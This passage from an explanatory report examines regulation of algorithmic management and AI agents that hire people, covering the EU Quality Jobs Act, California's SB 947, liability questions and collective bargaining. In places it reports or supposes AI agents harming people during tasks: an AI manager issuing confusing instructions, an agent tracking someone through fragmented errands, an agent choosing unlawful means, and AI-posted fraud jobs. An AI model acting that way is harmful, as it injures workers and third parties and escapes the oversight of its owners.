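The European Commission plans to fill part of the gap with a Quality Jobs Act. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas, and mentions more transparent decisions and protection from excessive monitoring. In December 2025, the European Parliament had asked for a directive that would also guarantee that workers are informed and consulted. Pape reports that trade unions want binding rules that keep a human in control,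 while the employers' group BusinessEurope warns that too much regulation could make European companies less competitive.

According to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), the Commission should publish its proposal on 15 December. Even a strong proposal would take years to reach workers. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in 2021, and five years later most governments still weren't ready.

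Transparency alone may also achieve little. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) cites an EU survey in which 62% of respondents knew their employer used digital technology to manage work, but only 18% had received a detailed explanation of it.

### California's second attempt

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses" bill in October 2025. The bill would have required employers to tell workers about software that affected their schedules, assignments and discipline. Newsom objected that this requirement covered even harmless tools.

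Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 947, in September 2026. He approved seven of nine union-backed AI bills, including this one, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) gives the main terms. An employer can't discipline or dismiss anyone on the basis of AI alone. An employer that relies primarily on AI must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files. The worker must receive written notice, a description of the data used and the name of someone who can explain the decision.

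Checking an AI's recommendation against other information works well if that information comes from people. At Andon Market, the AI manager Luna wrote the attendance rules and supervised the staff, so a reviewer there could be checking Luna's recommendation against Luna's own records. Strangers who each do one piece of a job have no peers to review them. The law would be more useful in such cases if it required the reviewer to gather some evidence that the AI hadn't produced, starting with the worker's own account.

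SB 947 might not have changed the outcome at Andon Market, where people knew about the lateness before they approved the dismissal. It would have given the employee a stronger right to an explanation, but it would not have covered the months of confusing instructions, because those weren't disciplinary decisions.

Like most California laws signed in September, SB 947 should take effect in January 2027 at the earliest. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes other laws from the same group, including a ban on using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotions and a rule that licensed healthcare workers must make clinical decisions. The healthcare rule protects professional judgement as well as jobs, because a nurse or doctor can still depart from the AI's plan.

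Some American rules are already in force, but most concern discrimination. Since January 2026, an Illinois law has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal, and it bans discriminatory uses. Diez explains in *From Hire to Fire* that New York City's Local Law 144 requires certain employment tools to have had a bias audit within the past year. An AI manager that gave every worker the same impossible schedule could still pass such an audit.

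### When an agent hires a stranger

All these laws are easiest to apply when the employer is obvious. Suppose a letting agency's AI coordinator hires someone through a marketplace such as RentAHuman to show applicants round a flat, and nobody at the agency reads the posting. The person hired falls on an unlit staircase and breaks a wrist.

The first difficulty is identifying the other party to the contract. JURIST's commentary lists the agent's developer, the company that owns the account and the marketplace as candidates, and argues that no contract or labour law was written for this arrangement. Diez argues nearly the opposite, that employment laws already apply when a business delegates decisions to AI and that many new regulations only make this clear.

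Diez's position seems stronger on the contract itself. Most US states have adopted a model law from 1999 under which a person and a computer program can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. The agency set up the coordinator to hire people, so a court would probably hold the agency to the deal. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal likewise rejected Air Canada's attempt to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. JURIST's concern is more serious when the account is anonymous, or when the owner and the developer blame each other.

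Whether the agency is also the host's employer is much less certain. JURIST notes that Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their fares, routes and access to the app. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The JURIST commentary argues that an AI system's exact instructions strengthen the case for employment because they leave the worker little room for judgement. But the host accepted a single short job and could have refused it.

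California uses a stricter test than most places. With many exceptions, a business has to treat someone as an employee unless the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work. Showing flats is a letting agency's usual business, so the agency would struggle to show that the person doing it isn't an employee. A private owner letting her only flat would have a better argument.

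The answer largely determines who pays for the broken wrist.

| Situation | Who pays | What the host has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The host is an employee, in a place with workers' compensation | The employer or its insurer | That the injury came from the work |
| The host is self-employed and someone was careless | The careless party, perhaps the building's owner | Carelessness, and that it caused the fall |
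| A defect in the AI system caused the fall | Possibly the system's supplier | The defect, and that it caused the fall |
| The host is self-employed and nobody was at fault | The host, or the host's own insurance | Nothing, because there is nobody to claim from |

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which governments have to put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes claims against suppliers somewhat easier. It treats software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the supplier was careless. But someone who saw only a fragment of the plan could find it hard to prove that a coordinator's instruction was defective.

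Dividing work into pieces also makes carelessness harder to prove. Suppose the repairer had reported the broken light, and the coordinator had filed the report without warning the host. The report would have been in the agency's software without anyone at the agency having seen it. The host's best argument would be that an agency that invites safety reports should have someone read them.

Liability for an unlawful task depends on what the agent's owner intended. JURIST gives the example of an agent that tracks someone's daily routine through small errands, each done by a different worker. If the owner wanted to stalk that person, the owner is responsible, like anyone else who uses unwitting helpers to commit a crime. The workers generally aren't guilty if they had no reason to suspect anything, though a worker who agrees to something plainly illegal can't blame the agent.

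The case is harder when an owner gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent comes up with an unlawful way to reach it. Crimes usually require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and the owner may have had none of these. JURIST describes this as a new gap, because earlier tools didn't routinely generate instructions that their operators couldn't foresee. Diez would look to civil claims such as negligence, which depend on whether the business took reasonable care.

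That gap should shrink as people learn what agents do. Mehta and Deshkumar found postings that recruited workers for fraud within weeks of RentAHuman's opening. After several years of such reports, an owner who lets an agent hire strangers without limits will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected trouble.

Vendors may also be legally responsible for their systems. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company that supplied employers' screening software, and a US court allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide collective action. The ruling doesn't establish that Workday discriminated, but it shows that a vendor can face a discrimination claim over software that employers chose to use.

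### Bargaining over the system

A right to challenge a dismissal doesn't change the rest of an AI system's plan for the work. Aloisi and De Stefano want unions to bargain over whether an employer introduces such a system and how it works. They argue that workers have no real influence if the employer tells them about the system only shortly before installing it.

German law comes closest to this. Where employees have elected a works council, the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. This can affect goals indirectly. If the home carers had a works council that refused to let their phones record punctuality, the coordinator would have to find another measure of a good visit.

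Aloisi and De Stefano also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation with workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains from new technology. This resembles the better results from self-managing groups. Three firms are too few to show how often this would happen elsewhere, particularly in countries where managers have less experience sharing such decisions.

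American unions have won some limits on AI by contract. The news company Politico agreed to give its journalists' union 60 days' notice of technology that would substantially change their jobs, and to bargain over it. It also promised human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the agreement by introducing AI-written summaries and reports. The ruling is evidence that such a clause can bind an employer.

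Other well-known agreements from 2025 deal with AI and machines replacing people. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports. Video game performers won an agreement that requires companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them and lets them suspend that consent during a strike. Both agreements protect jobs, but a port could keep every dockworker and still let an AI system plan their work.

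| Instrument | Protection for one worker | Workers' say over the system |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Explanation, review and a human decision on dismissal | Consultation before changes, but no veto |
| AI Act | Notice and human oversight | None beyond notice to representatives |
| California's SB 947 | Human review and written notice | None |
| German works council law | Indirect, through limits on monitoring | Agreement needed for monitoring technology |
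| Politico contract | Human oversight of AI in newsgathering | Notice and bargaining over major changes |
| Dockworkers' contract | Job security | Ban on fully automated equipment |
| Video game performers' contract | Consent to a digital replica | Joint suspension of consent during a strike |

Workers whom an AI agent hires for an hour have no works council or union contract. They would gain the most from bargaining together because each is so easy to replace. In the United States, however, self-employed people who agree on a joint price can risk breaking antitrust law. California made an exception in 2025 that lets ride-hailing drivers unionise and bargain while remaining self-employed. Those drivers know which companies to bargain with, but workers on an agent marketplace would first have to find one another. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give workers a private channel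 for contacting each other, but this would help only if the marketplace counts as a platform that organises their work.
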